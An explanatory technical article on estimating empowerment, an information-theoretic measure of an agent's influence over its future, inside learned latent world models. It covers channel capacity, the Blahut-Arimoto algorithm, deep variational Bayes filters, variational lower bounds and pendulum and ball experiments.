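# Estimating empowerment inside learned latent world models

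## What empowerment is, and why a learned model is needed to estimate it

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence its own future. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a person, a robot, or a program moving through a simulated maze. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. It treats the agent's actions as messages and the later state of the world as the signal received. The more reliably an observer could work out the action from the later state, the higher the empowerment. Empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same result, and it increases as the agent can bring about more clearly different futures.

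In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a utility function that need not be redesigned for each new task. One of their motivating examples was the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves is better off, other things being equal. Researchers have since used empowerment to make simulated agents balance poles and run from predators without rewarding them for either.

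Empowerment is easy to calculate in a small maze with known rules. A robot with a camera doesn't know the rules that govern its surroundings, and they can be in too many states to list. A latent world model can address this. It is a neural network that compresses observations into a short vector and learns how that vector changes when the agent acts. The empowerment calculation then runs in the compressed space, so its accuracy depends on the quality of the compression and the learned dynamics.

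### From mutual information to empowerment

The starting point is entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a variable Y with probabilities p(y),

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

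I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Mutual information is symmetric, so H(X) − H(X | Y) equals H(Y) − H(Y | X). Methods for estimating empowerment use both forms, measuring either how well the action predicts the outcome or how well the outcome predicts the action.

A channel is a conditional distribution p(y | x), which gives the probability of each output y for a given input x. The mutual information between input and output depends on both the channel and how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information over all input distributions, so it depends only on the channel.

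Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to a later state. In the notation of Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, with s for the current state, A for the action and S′ for the state that follows,

E(s) = max over ω(a | s) of I(A; S′ | s).

The distribution ω is the source distribution, the mix of actions that probes the channel.

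For example, an agent can push a switch up or down, but one time in ten the switch lands in the opposite position to the one intended. If the agent pushes each way half the time, the final position has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits remain once the push is known. The mutual information is therefore 0.53 bits. Because the switch is symmetric, no other mix of pushes gives more, so this is also the empowerment. Pushing up nine times in ten would give a mutual information of only 0.21 bits. Empowerment would be zero if the switch landed at random, but 1 bit if it always went the wrong way, because the agent could push the other way. Empowerment depends on whether different actions lead to distinguishable results, regardless of how the actions are labelled.

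Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a review of the field, show that in a discrete deterministic world empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For example, an agent on a grid might be able to step in four directions or stay put. In an open cell, the five actions lead to five different states, so empowerment is log2 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it was, as staying put does. The agent can then reach only three states, so empowerment is log2 3 = 1.58 bits.

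Conditioning on the current state can change the calculated empowerment. Suppose a perfectly reliable switch has its wiring reversed in half of all situations. An agent that can tell which wiring it faces has one bit of empowerment in either case. If the calculation averages over the two wirings, each push leads to each result half the time, and the calculated empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues make the general point that empowerment averaged over known states can be positive even when a calculation that ignores the state gives zero.

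Empowerment also requires the channel from action to outcome to be causal, meaning that it describes what happens when something sets the action, as in an experiment. This may not be clear from correlations in recorded behaviour. People who open umbrellas are often standing on wet pavements a minute later, but rain causes both. Observed data are enough only if one can rule out a common cause of action and outcome, as well as any effect of the outcome on the action. A model learned from recordings of past behaviour has the same problem unless its state includes common causes such as the rain.

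### Longer horizons and the choice of what to sense

One step is often too short to show what a situation offers. An agent in the middle of a small closed room and an agent on an open plain have the same one-step empowerment if the walls are more than a step away. The n-step version replaces the single action with a sequence:

Eₙ(s) = max over ω(a₁, …, aₙ | s) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s),

where Sₙ is the state after the last action. The usual calculation is open-loop: it fixes each sequence in advance and makes no adjustment along the way. This lets one treat a whole sequence as if it were a single action.

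Klyubin and colleagues worked out that an agent on an unbounded open grid can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. Two steps give 13 cells, or 3.70 bits of empowerment, and five give 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. In a walled maze of 10 by 10 cells, their ten-step values ran from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. Cells with high values tended to lie a short average distance from the rest of the maze, so a local calculation reflected something about the global layout. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody has worked out when this holds in general; a world can change completely just past the horizon. Over very long horizons, empowerment can stop distinguishing between places. In a hundred steps, an agent can get from any cell of such a maze to any other, so every cell has the same empowerment, log2 100 = 6.64 bits.

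In the original definition, the channel ends at the agent's own sensor, where the later formula has S′. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv explain this choice in their 2005 companion paper, *Empowerment*, using the example of turning a page. If someone observes only which page is open, turning it with the left hand or the right gives the same result, but if they also feel their hands move, the results differ. The number of outcomes an action has therefore depends on what is observed, and the paper defines this as whatever the agent itself perceives.

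Their experiment with a box on the open grid shows how much this choice matters. They calculated five-step empowerment around the box, varying whether the agent could push it and whether the sensor registered its position. When the agent could push the box and the sensor registered it, empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far away to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because paths ending in the same cell could leave the box in different places. When the agent could still push the box but the sensor registered only the agent's own position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, because the calculation no longer included the box's movements. When the box could not move, the two sensors gave identical maps, with slightly lower empowerment near the box because it stood in the agent's way.

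A sensor can also register too much. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that senses every action it has taken. Each action sequence then ends in a distinct state, so empowerment is again the same everywhere, equal to the logarithm of the number of sequences. All of this applies to a learned model, where the latent state takes the place of the sensor.

### The source distribution is not a plan of action

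The source distribution ω is distinct from the behaviour policy, which picks the actions the agent actually executes. In the grid corner, the best source distribution gives each of the three reachable cells a probability of one third, whereas an agent seeking high empowerment would walk out of the corner. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) uses separate symbols for the two and trains the behaviour policy to pass through states where the estimated empowerment is high. Mohamed and Rezende use a simpler rule, choosing the action with the highest expected empowerment in the next state. They also mention using ω to act, but observe that it has a large variance because it is meant to spread the agent evenly over all reachable states.

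*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) stresses that empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, not on the policy. The mutual information between the actions an agent takes and their results can never exceed its empowerment, and may be far lower. For example, if an agent always turns left in a certain room, this mutual information is zero there because the action never varies, but the agent's empowerment in that room may still be two bits. Measuring empowerment from recorded behaviour is therefore a common mistake, since the record shows only how much of its influence the agent used. Later work separates potential empowerment, which is what the agent could do, from effective empowerment, which is what its policies achieve.

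The definition of empowerment allows one agent to calculate another's. A household robot could estimate the empowerment of the person it lives with and act to raise it. Researchers have proposed this as an objective for assistants because it doesn't require inferring what the person wants. An assistant that guesses goals will help with the wrong one when it guesses badly, whereas clearing a blocked doorway lets a person reach more rooms, whichever one they were heading for. But the objective also ignores whether the person gets what they want. Salge and colleagues warn of the same problem for an agent maximising its own empowerment, which will not seek out a desired state if that state is not highly empowered. The box experiment suggests that an assistant will also miss a loss of empowerment when something the person cares about moving gets stuck, if its sensors don't detect that thing.

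### Exact computation and where it stops

For a finite channel with noise, the standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto devised independently in 1972. It begins with some source distribution, usually a uniform one. For each action it computes how distinctive the consequences are,

d(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) ln [ p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s) ],

where the sum runs over outcomes and p(s′ | s) is the overall distribution of outcomes under the current source. It then multiplies the probability of each action by exp d(a), rescales so that the probabilities add up to one, and repeats until the estimate settles.

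In the grid corner, one round of the update is enough to reach the maximum. With a uniform distribution over the five actions, the agent stays in its cell with probability 3/5, and the mutual information is 1.37 bits. The update lowers the probability of each of the three actions that leave the agent in place from 1/5 to 1/9 and raises that of each of the two real moves to 1/3. All three outcomes are then equally likely, so the mutual information is log2 3, or about 1.58 bits.

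The calculation requires the channel itself, p(s′ | s, a), for every action the agent might take, including those it has never tried. The algorithm must also run through all the action sequences and all the outcomes. Mohamed and Rezende give its complexity as on the order of Nᴷ S² for N actions, horizon K and S states. With five actions, a horizon of five gives 3,125 sequences, and a horizon of ten gives nearly ten million. The number of states can be a bigger problem. A grid of 20 by 20 cells has 400 positions, and Mohamed and Rezende ran the exact algorithm on environments of up to that size. But a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values, or roughly 10¹²⁰, which is too many for any computer to enumerate, and a real camera image is far larger.

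The method fails for a different reason when actions are continuous, such as the torque on a motor, because they can't all be listed. Dividing continuous values into bins makes them countable but can create empowerment that isn't there. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with positions rounded to the nearest whole number. The agent can reach two different bins from 1.5 but only one from 1.0, even though it can move the same way from both positions. Very fine bins don't solve the problem, because with limited data each action then appears to have a unique outcome and every state gets the maximum empowerment value.

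If an agent can choose any real number as its action and sense the exact result, one action can carry unlimited information, so empowerment is infinite. In continuous settings, empowerment is finite only if the channel is noisy or the agent's sensing is limited. In a simulation with no natural noise, researchers have to add noise or limit sensing themselves, and the empowerment value depends on what they choose.

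### What a latent world model supplies

Consider a camera pointed at a swinging pendulum. Each image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, yet two quantities, the angle and the speed, settle where the pendulum goes next for any given push. A latent world model tries to find such a short description without anyone naming the quantities in advance. Its encoder is a network that turns observations into a latent state, a vector that stands for the current situation. One image doesn't show speed, so the encoder often has to take in a run of images and past actions. The transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, usually as a probability distribution. The decoder turns a latent state back into a predicted observation; in many models its main use is in training, where comparing its output with the real image reveals what the latent state has lost. (Mohamed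 and Rezende use "encoder" and "decoder" in another sense, for the passage from action to outcome and back again.)

The transition model is the missing channel. Writing z for the current latent state and Z′ for the next, the quantity one estimates is

max over ω(a | z) of I(A; Z′ | z).

Karl and colleagues estimated empowerment with a deep variational Bayes filter, a latent model that learns its dynamics from raw sensor data. The model provided the missing channel from actions to future states and handled the large observations, but they still needed an approximation to maximise over continuous actions.

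A learned model is helpful for estimating empowerment, though not strictly needed. In 2015, Mohamed and Rezende trained their estimator directly on transitions the agent experienced, because they judged that accurate generative models were still too hard to learn. But an agent in the real world sees only one outcome each time it encounters a situation, and it can't go back to try a different action. A transition model can generate any number of outcomes from the same starting point. If the model is differentiable, as Karl and colleagues' is, researchers can also compute how a small change in an action would alter the result, and use that to improve the source distribution and the behaviour policy.

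The drawback of using a learned model is that the estimate measures empowerment within the model. Salge and colleagues had already distinguished an agent's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and its world, from the value the agent computes for itself, which is an approximation that a poor world model will skew.

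## Learning a latent dynamics model from observations

How much a world model biases the empowerment estimate depends on what the model learned in training. A network can learn to reconstruct camera images almost perfectly while learning very little about motion, and without motion there is no channel from actions to future states to measure. The deep variational Bayes filter (DVBF) was an early attempt to learn both reconstruction and motion from raw images. *Deep Variational Bayes Filters* (Karl, Soelch and colleagues, 2016) introduced it, and Karl and colleagues used a modified version in their 2017 work on empowerment.

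### The model and its training objective

The DVBF is a state-space model. It assumes that a hidden state evolves over time and that each image depends only on the hidden state at that moment. With x for observations, z for latent states and a for actions, the generative model is

p(x₁, …, x_T, z₁, …, z_T | a₁, …, a_T) = p(z₁) · ∏ p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t) · ∏ p(x_t | z_t).

The factors are a distribution over initial states, the transition, and the emission model (the decoder). To generate a video of a pendulum, one draws an initial state, applies the transition once for each action, and decodes every state into an image.

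The formula assumes that z_t contains all information from the past that is relevant to the future, and estimating empowerment requires this too. If the latent state of a pendulum omits its speed, the channel from that state averages over fast and slow swings, much as averaging over two wirings made a reliable switch look useless.

Training should make the recorded images probable under the model, but the exact probability requires an integral over every possible latent path. Variational inference avoids the integral with a recognition network, q, which looks at a recording and proposes latent paths that could have produced it. This gives the evidence lower bound,

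ln p(x | a) ≥ E_q[ln p(x | z)] − KL(q ‖ p).

The first term is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder can reconstruct the real images from the proposed paths. The second is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Here it measures how far the proposals depart from the generative model's distribution before the images are observed. In the pendulum experiment of Karl and colleagues, the terms were 802.06 and 3.50, giving a bound of 798.56. The 2017 empowerment paper by Karl and colleagues has a plus sign before the KL term. This must be a misprint, because a plus sign would reward disagreement between q and the model, and the expression would no longer be a lower bound.

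### Building the latent path through the transition

The earlier Deep Kalman Filter (Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag, 2015) has the same kind of objective. Its recognition network outputs the latent states directly, and the decoder reconstructs the images from them. The transition appears only in the KL term, so reconstruction errors do not correct the dynamics.

The decoder needs a pendulum's angle, but not its speed, to reconstruct a single image. The recognition network can therefore support good reconstructions with states that contain only the angle, which leaves the transition model to predict the next state without the speed. Karl and colleagues conjecture that training then gets stuck because changing the states to make them more predictable would temporarily worsen the reconstructions.

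In the DVBF, the recognition network outputs a correction, w_t, and the transition function computes the state:

z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t, w_t).

For a given correction, f is deterministic and differentiable, so the error in reconstructing x_{t+1} backpropagates through f to z_t and the steps before it, and training adjusts f's parameters to reduce that error. Storing the speed in z_t now improves the reconstructions, because the next angle depends on the speed.

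The network could still ignore z_t and a_t and pack the whole next state into w_t. The KL term discourages this by comparing the corrections with a prior, a normal distribution centred on zero, and penalising those that are large or very informative. Training therefore favours a transition that predicts what it can and leaves only the remainder to w_t. When the model generates a sequence without images, it draws w_t from the prior. The first state has no predecessor, so a separate network infers it from the recorded sequence, which lets that state include speed.

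### What the DVBF recovered

Karl and colleagues trained the model on 500 sequences of 15 images, each 16 by 16 pixels, of a simulated pendulum under random torques. Random actions satisfy the causal requirement because no feature of the scene influences both the action and its result.

The model had three latent dimensions, and a linear regression was used to recover the pendulum's true angle and angular velocity from them. The results were scored by R², the share of the variation that the regression explains. For the sine and cosine of the angle, the DVBF scored 0.961 and 0.982, and the Deep Kalman Filter scored 0.929 and 0.979. For angular velocity, the DVBF scored 0.916 and the Deep Kalman Filter 0.035. The Deep Kalman Filter had learned the pendulum's position but almost nothing about its velocity, yet its lower bound was 784.70, less than 2% below that of the DVBF.

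In a second experiment, a ball moved around a box under two-dimensional control. The model had four latent dimensions, and coloured plots show position in two of them and velocity in the other two. Karl and colleagues give no regression scores for the ball.

They also had the model predict 45 images of the pendulum from a single starting state, three times the length of a training sequence, and the predictions stayed close to the real images. This is a fairly easy test, because the pendulum had friction and no applied torque, so it would end up hanging still and small errors would tend to die out. For empowerment, it matters more whether the model correctly predicts how different torques lead to different futures.

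### A locally linear transition and its noise

The transition in these experiments was locally linear:

z_{t+1} = F_t z_t + B_t a_t + C_t w_t.

Here F_t carries the current state forward, B_t determines how far an action moves it, and C_t scales the random part. Each is a weighted mixture of learned matrices, and a small network computes the weights from z_t. The pendulum model had 16 sets of these learned matrices. The dynamics are therefore close to linear around any one state, but a hanging pendulum and an upright one can get quite different matrices.

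Empowerment depends on how B_t compares with C_t. Suppose two pushes move a latent coordinate to +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. An observer who guesses the push from the sign of the result is wrong about 2% of the time, and the sign carries 0.84 bits about the push. With the same pushes and a noise standard deviation of 2, the observer is wrong 31% of the time and the sign carries only 0.11 bits. Doubling the scale of the latent space would not change these figures, because the effect of the pushes and the noise would both double.

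In the 2017 version, Karl and colleagues used a network that outputs a mean μ_trans and a variance σ²_trans for the next state, and they drew the samples for their empowerment estimate from that distribution. The variance comes from training, and in this version it affects only the KL term. If μ_q and σ²_q are the mean and variance of the state after the recognition network has taken in the new image, and everything else stays fixed, the KL term is smallest when

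σ²_trans = average of [ σ²_q + (μ_q − μ_trans)² ].

The learned noise includes any uncertainty that remains after seeing the image, plus the squared prediction error. Randomness in the world and a poor model fit both add to this noise. Even if a ball moves with perfect regularity, its learned transition will be noisy wherever the network predicts it badly, and the agent will appear to have less influence there than it really has.

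### Correcting the latent state with new observations

A model that runs on its own predictions accumulates errors. Filtering limits the damage by combining each prediction with the newest observation. In the 2017 version, the recognition network multiplies two Gaussian distributions over the current state, one from the transition and one from the latest image. Their product is also Gaussian, with mean

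μ_q = (μ_trans σ²_meas + μ_meas σ̄²_trans) / (σ²_meas + σ̄²_trans),

where μ_meas and σ²_meas come from the image. The variance σ̄²_trans is a separate one that the network learns for filtering, while the mean μ_trans is the one the generative transition uses. The source with the smaller variance gets more weight. If the transition predicts 2.0 with a variance of 0.04 and the image indicates 2.3 with a variance of 0.01, the combined estimate is 2.24.

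With those variances, the image has a weight of 0.8. If the transition overshoots by 0.1 at every step, the latent state is off by 3 after 30 steps without observations, but with an accurate image at each step the error settles at 0.025. A single image doesn't show speed, so the image's variance should be large for speed, and the estimate of speed should rely mostly on the transition.

Karl and colleagues filtered this way when they ran their trained policies in the real environment, which kept the latent state from diverging from the true one. But filtering corrects only the starting point of an empowerment calculation. The calculation compares futures that haven't happened yet, so there are no images to correct them, and the transition model has to be accurate on its own.

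Splitting the recognition network into these two parts may matter more than letting reconstruction errors train the generative transition directly. In *β-DVBF*, Das, Karl and colleagues (2019) trained a version that keeps the split but uses entirely separate parameters for the generative transition and the one used in filtering, so reconstruction errors no longer train the generative transition directly. Its latent states still had a correlation of 0.73 with the pendulum's velocity, compared with 0.97 for a DVBF with a shared mean and 0.10 for the Deep Kalman Filter. Das and colleagues conjecture that the split helps because it builds the general form of a Bayesian filter into the network, leaving fewer ways to explain the images without any dynamics.

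### When a good score hides poor dynamics

The earlier problem returned with larger images, because the reconstruction term adds up errors over every pixel while the KL term covers only the latent dimensions and so has hardly any weight. To compensate, Das and colleagues multiplied the KL term by a factor β, which they suggest setting to roughly the number of observation dimensions divided by the number of latent dimensions.

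Their main test used a ball rolling in a box, filmed from the ball's own viewpoint in colour images of 96 by 128 pixels. Each observation therefore had 36,864 numbers, compared with 128 latent dimensions. Raising β from 1 to 128 increased the correlations between the latent states and the ball's two velocity components from 0.10 each to 0.75 and 0.90. It also cut the error of ten-step predictions by about half, but made one-step predictions slightly worse. The rule for choosing β is loose. For a simpler bouncing ball it gives 64, but the largest value they report trying is 16.

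Das and colleagues then trained an empowerment-seeking policy in the reweighted model. The policy moved the ball away from the walls, as expected, but across many runs the ball's positions also formed a grid. They suspect this came from the repeating pattern painted on the walls, because the policy favours places where a movement changes the view a lot.

Klushyn, Kurle and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Matters*, show more directly that the evidence lower bound is a poor measure of how well a model has learned the dynamics. (The date is that of a recent posting. The paper cites nothing newer than 2021 and was probably first published around then.) They returned to the pendulum images with "smoother" versions of both models, which infer each state from later images as well as earlier ones. The usual training method, annealing, changes the relative weight of the reconstruction and KL terms on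 a fixed schedule. Their alternative, constrained optimisation, sets a target for reconstruction quality. The model first learns to reconstruct images to that standard. It then starts learning the transition, and training reduces the KL term while holding reconstruction near the target. In some runs they also replaced the standard normal prior on the first state with a learned one, because recordings cut into short pieces can begin in almost any state.

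| Model and training | Lower bound | Velocity R² | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Kalman, annealing | 804.0 | 0.040 | 0.0212 |
| DVB smoother, annealing | 803.1 | 0.237 | 0.0047 |
| DVB smoother, constrained | 803.8 | 0.980 | 0.0009 |
| Deep Kalman, constrained, learned prior | 804.7 | 0.990 | 0.0017 |
| DVB smoother, constrained, learned prior | 804.3 | 0.989 | 0.0006 |

The Deep Kalman model in the first row has a slightly higher bound than the DVB smoother in the third, but its prediction error is more than twenty times as large. Choosing between them by the bound would select the Deep Kalman model, which did not capture the velocity.

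These results also weaken the original explanation for the DVBF's success. The Deep Kalman model recovered velocity almost perfectly once the training method changed, even though its reconstruction errors still did not pass through the transition. The DVB smoother had that path but mostly failed with annealing. The path probably helps, as the lower prediction errors with it suggest, but the balance between the two terms seems to matter at least as much. All of this evidence comes from small simulations in which the true velocity is known. With a real camera it usually isn't, so a sensible substitute is to compare multi-step predictions with what happens under different sequences of actions.

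### What later models changed

Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced the recurrent state-space model in 2019, and the Dreamer agents that followed learn their behaviour inside models of this kind. The model adds a recurrent network whose memory, h_t, summarises past latent states and actions. The distribution of the next latent state, z_t, depends on this memory. When Klushyn and colleagues trained such a model on the pendulum, z_t predicted the angle with an R² of 0.915 but the velocity with an R² of only 0.086. The velocity was in the memory, and predictions that started from the fifth image, when the memory contained some history, had less than a sixth of the error of those that started from the first.

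This is not a defect in Dreamer, which uses h_t and z_t together as its state, but it complicates estimating empowerment. The starting point has to include the memory, h_t, or the calculation averages over velocities. But if the outcome also includes the memory, empowerment could be high everywhere, as it was for the agent that senses all its own actions. This is because the memory updates deterministically from the action, so it can hold a trace of every action, whether or not the action changed anything in the world. A safer choice is to condition on both h_t and z_t but measure the outcome in later latent states z or in decoded observations.

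Other models drop the decoder and predict entirely in latent space. DeepMind's MuZero (2019), which plays board games and Atari games, trains its latent states to predict rewards, the value of positions and good moves. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learns from video by predicting the encodings of missing parts, and a version for robots predicts the encoding that follows an action. Without a decoder, training needs another way to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector. Prediction would then be perfect, but empowerment would be zero because every action would lead to the same latent state.

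MuZero and the robot version of V-JEPA 2 output a single next state, whereas the DVBF outputs a distribution. A single prediction is often enough for planning, but anyone estimating empowerment with continuous actions has to add noise, as they would in a noiseless simulation.

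## Computing a variational lower bound inside the learned model

A trained transition model gives the distribution of the next latent state for any action, but empowerment needs one more ingredient. Mutual information compares p(z′ | z, a) with the overall distribution of next states,

p(z′ | z) = ∫ ω(a | z) p(z′ | z, a) da.

When a neural network computes the transition and the actions are continuous, this integral has no closed form. It also changes whenever ω changes, so a search for the best source distribution would have to recompute it at every step for every state. Karl and colleagues avoid computing it by maximising a lower bound on the mutual information. Barber and Agakov derived this bound for communication over noisy channels in *The IM Algorithm* (2003).

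### Deriving the bound

Because mutual information is symmetric, one can measure how well the outcome predicts the action:

I(A; Z′ | z) = E[ ln p(a | z′, z) − ln ω(a | z) ].

The average runs over actions drawn from ω and the states they lead to. The distribution p(a | z′, z) is the planning distribution: given the states before and after, it is the probability that each action was the one taken. By Bayes' rule it equals ω(a | z) p(z′ | z, a) / p(z′ | z), so the difficult integral is still there in the denominator. But a network can now approximate the whole planning distribution. Writing q(a | z′, z) for the network's version gives

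Î = E[ ln q(a | z′, z) − ln ω(a | z) ].

When one subtracts this from the exact expression, ω cancels:

I − Î = E[ ln p(a | z′, z) − ln q(a | z′, z) ] = E over z′ of KL( p(a | z′, z) ‖ q(a | z′, z) ).

A KL divergence is never negative, so Î cannot exceed I. The two are equal when q matches the planning distribution. For a fixed ω, I does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the bound also narrows the gap. Training q is ordinary supervised learning, in which the network takes two successive states as input and predicts the action between them. It requires sampling from the transition but not evaluating the integral.

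Suppose the agent pushes each way half the time on the switch that lands in the wrong position one time in ten. The true planning distribution then gives a probability of 0.9 to the push that matches the final position. If q does the same, the bound equals the mutual information, 0.53 bits. If q gives that push only 0.6, the bound drops to 0.20 bits. If q is slightly overconfident and gives it 0.99, the bound is 0.32 bits. If q is extremely overconfident and gives it 0.9999, the bound is −0.33 bits, although mutual information is never negative. Barber and Agakov got a few negative bounds in their experiments on decoding mobile phone signals and left them out of a plot.

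They used the bound the other way round from empowerment. Their source was fixed, and they adjusted the channel so that it would transmit more. For empowerment, the dynamics fix the channel and the source is adjustable:

Ê(z) = max over ω and q of Î ≤ E(z).

The estimate can fall below E(z) because training has not found the best source or because q is inaccurate. E(z) is the empowerment of the channel that supplies the samples, so with a learned transition the inequality bounds empowerment in the model and does not directly bound it in the real world.

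A lower bound can also rank states in the wrong order. Suppose one state has 2.0 bits of empowerment and an estimate of 1.2, while another has 1.5 bits and an estimate of 1.4. A policy trained on the estimates will head for the second. This could easily happen in the method of Karl and colleagues, where ω and q are both Gaussians whose means and variances are computed by networks. If an agent can reach the same spot by passing a pillar on the left or on the right, the planning distribution has two peaks, and a Gaussian can only cover them with one broad peak. The bound is then looser near the pillar than in the open, so states near the pillar look worse than they are. Karl and colleagues point out that more flexible families of distributions exist, but they did not use them.

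### Optimising the bound without a model

Mohamed and Rezende had already applied the bound to empowerment in 2015, training on the agent's recorded transitions. They alternated between two steps. In one they fitted q to recent experience. In the other they improved the source, which for a fixed q has a known best form:

ω*(a | s) ∝ exp( β u(s, a) ), where u(s, a) = E[ ln q(a | s′, s) ].

Mohamed and Rezende's method follows the same procedure as the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, except that it learns an approximation q of the planning distribution, which the exact algorithm computes with Bayes' rule. If q is exact, u(s, a) equals ln ω(a | s) + d(a), where d(a) is the distinctiveness score from Blahut-Arimoto. With β = 1, exponentiating u(s, a) gives the old probability of each action times exp d(a), which is the Blahut-Arimoto update.

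The factor β comes from a limit on the entropy of the source. Without some limit, the maximisation may have no finite maximum. For example, if the next state is the action plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the actions are Gaussian with variance v, the mutual information is ½ ln(1 + v/σ²), which grows without bound as v increases.

A second reason, from Karl and colleagues, is that changing ω does not change the actions and outcomes already recorded, so ln q stays the same and only −ln ω changes. Following that gradient alone makes the source as random as possible, whatever the actions achieve. Mohamed and Rezende restored the source's dependence on q by training a distribution h(a | s) and a scalar ψ(s) to minimize the squared error between ln h(a | s) + ψ(s) and β ln q(a | s′, s). After training, one pass through a network computes the empowerment estimate, ψ(s)/β.

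They also checked the estimates against exact values in small mazes, running Blahut-Arimoto on the true states and their own method on images of 20 by 20 pixels, with five actions and a horizon of five steps. Both methods found the highest empowerment in the middle of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped one, and near the doors of a two-room layout. In the two-room layout, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an R² of 0.90. These figures are compatible only if R² measured the distance from exact equality, not from a fitted line. The method therefore seems to have got the values somewhat wrong but ranked the positions almost perfectly, which is what matters for choosing actions.

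The remaining experiments had too many states for an exact calculation. In one, a locked door separated two rooms. Estimated empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In another, lava flowed through a maze, and the agent walled off a corridor with bricks to keep the lava out. These results are what one would expect from an agent that preserves its options, but they do not show that the estimates are accurate.

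### Sending gradients through the transition

Karl and colleagues replaced the recorded transitions with simulated ones. They wrote each random draw as a differentiable function of separate noise, a technique known as the reparametrisation trick:

a = μ_ω(z) + σ_ω(z) ε,  z′ = μ_trans(z, a) + σ_trans(z, a) ξ,

where ε and ξ come from standard normal distributions. If φ is a parameter of the source, its effect on ln q is

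d ln q / dφ = ( ∂ln q/∂a + ∂ln q/∂z′ · ∂z′/∂a ) · ∂a/∂φ.

A differentiable model provides ∂z′/∂a, the effect of a small change in the push, which a recording of a single outcome does not contain. Training can use this derivative to adjust the source towards pushes that q can identify from their results. Widening the source raises its entropy but lowers ln q if the extra actions are hard to recover from their results, so Karl and colleagues did not need the explicit entropy constraint.

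Karl and colleagues still needed to limit the actions. In the additive-noise example, the mutual information grows forever even with perfect gradients, because the gain in entropy always exceeds the loss in ln q. They passed each sampled action through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and scaled the result to the largest action the environment allows. The range of the motors thus serves much of the purpose of the earlier entropy constraint.

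Mohamed and Rezende gave the reparametrised bound in an appendix, but they considered their model-based methods less efficient and reported no experiments with them. Karl and colleagues believed they were the first to report experimental results.

The source can also be trained from fresh samples without a differentiable model. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes treating ln q − ln ω as a reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, which tries actions and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. This approach does not require ∂z′/∂a, but it has to learn by trial and error how changing an action affects the reward, which a derivative would give directly. Zhao and colleagues also used Karl and colleagues' method as their main baseline in a later comparison of estimators.

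### The training procedure

The algorithm trains three networks together: the behaviour policy π, the source ω and the approximate planning distribution q. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of starting states and let π act inside the model for T steps, producing latent paths z₁, …, z_T.
2. At every state on every path, draw one action from ω and one resulting state from the transition. This probe is a side branch, and the path continues with π's own action.
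3. Score the probe as ln q(a | z′, z) − ln ω(a | z).
4. Add up the scores, multiply them by a weight β, and combine them with a KL term between π and a standard normal distribution.
5. Adjust q and ω to raise the total, and adjust π to raise it as well.

Here β sets the importance of empowerment relative to the KL term, which is meant to stop the policy settling too early on a poor solution. It is unrelated to Mohamed and Rezende's β. In the pendulum experiment β rose from 5 to 2,000 over 800 rounds of training, so the KL term gradually became negligible. The published algorithm adds the KL term to a total that it maximises, which would push π away from the normal distribution. The accompanying text describes the term as a regulariser, so it should have a minus sign.

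Each probe is a very noisy measurement. For the unreliable switch, a probe scores +0.85 bits when the result matches the push and −2.32 bits when it does not, and only the average over many probes approaches 0.53 bits. The method can tolerate this noise because the networks take the state as an input, so learning from a probe at one state carries over to similar states, and no state needs a separate optimisation.

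Gradients through the transition also help train the policy. An early torque changes every later state of a pendulum, so the derivative of the empowerment at step 20 flows back through the model to the action at step 1. Training can then find that a push away from the top is worthwhile because it builds speed for the swing back. *World Models*, a survey from June 2026, lists backpropagation through the model as one of three main ways of using a learned model for control. The other two are generating extra training data and training a policy on imagined paths with a learned value function, as Dreamer does. After training, only π has to run, and choosing an action takes one pass through a small network. Karl and colleagues emphasise this speed because they want to control machines in real time.

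The procedure trains q and ω only at states on π's paths. In regions that π rarely enters, q is therefore likely to be inaccurate and the bound loose. The bound then underestimates empowerment there, which tends to make π even less likely to enter. Karl and colleagues do not test for this. The KL term may help early in training by keeping π fairly random.

### What the experiments found

There were four environments, all of them simulated. The figures for the four balls are for each ball.

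| Environment | Dynamics | Observation size | Latent size | Action size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Known | 2 | None | 1 |
| One ball in a box | Learned | 2 | 32 | 2 |
| Four balls in a box | Learned | 44 | 16 | 2 |
| Two-legged robot | Learned | 24 | 64 | 4 |

In the pendulum experiment, the agent observed the true angle and angular velocity, and gradients passed through the simulator's own equations rather than a learned model. The trained policy reliably swung the pendulum up from rest and balanced it. The map of summed empowerment peaked at the upright position. A path of rising values led there, and the best speed along it was close to the maximum. Earlier work had also found the upright position to be the most empowered, but relied on discrete actions or linearised dynamics.

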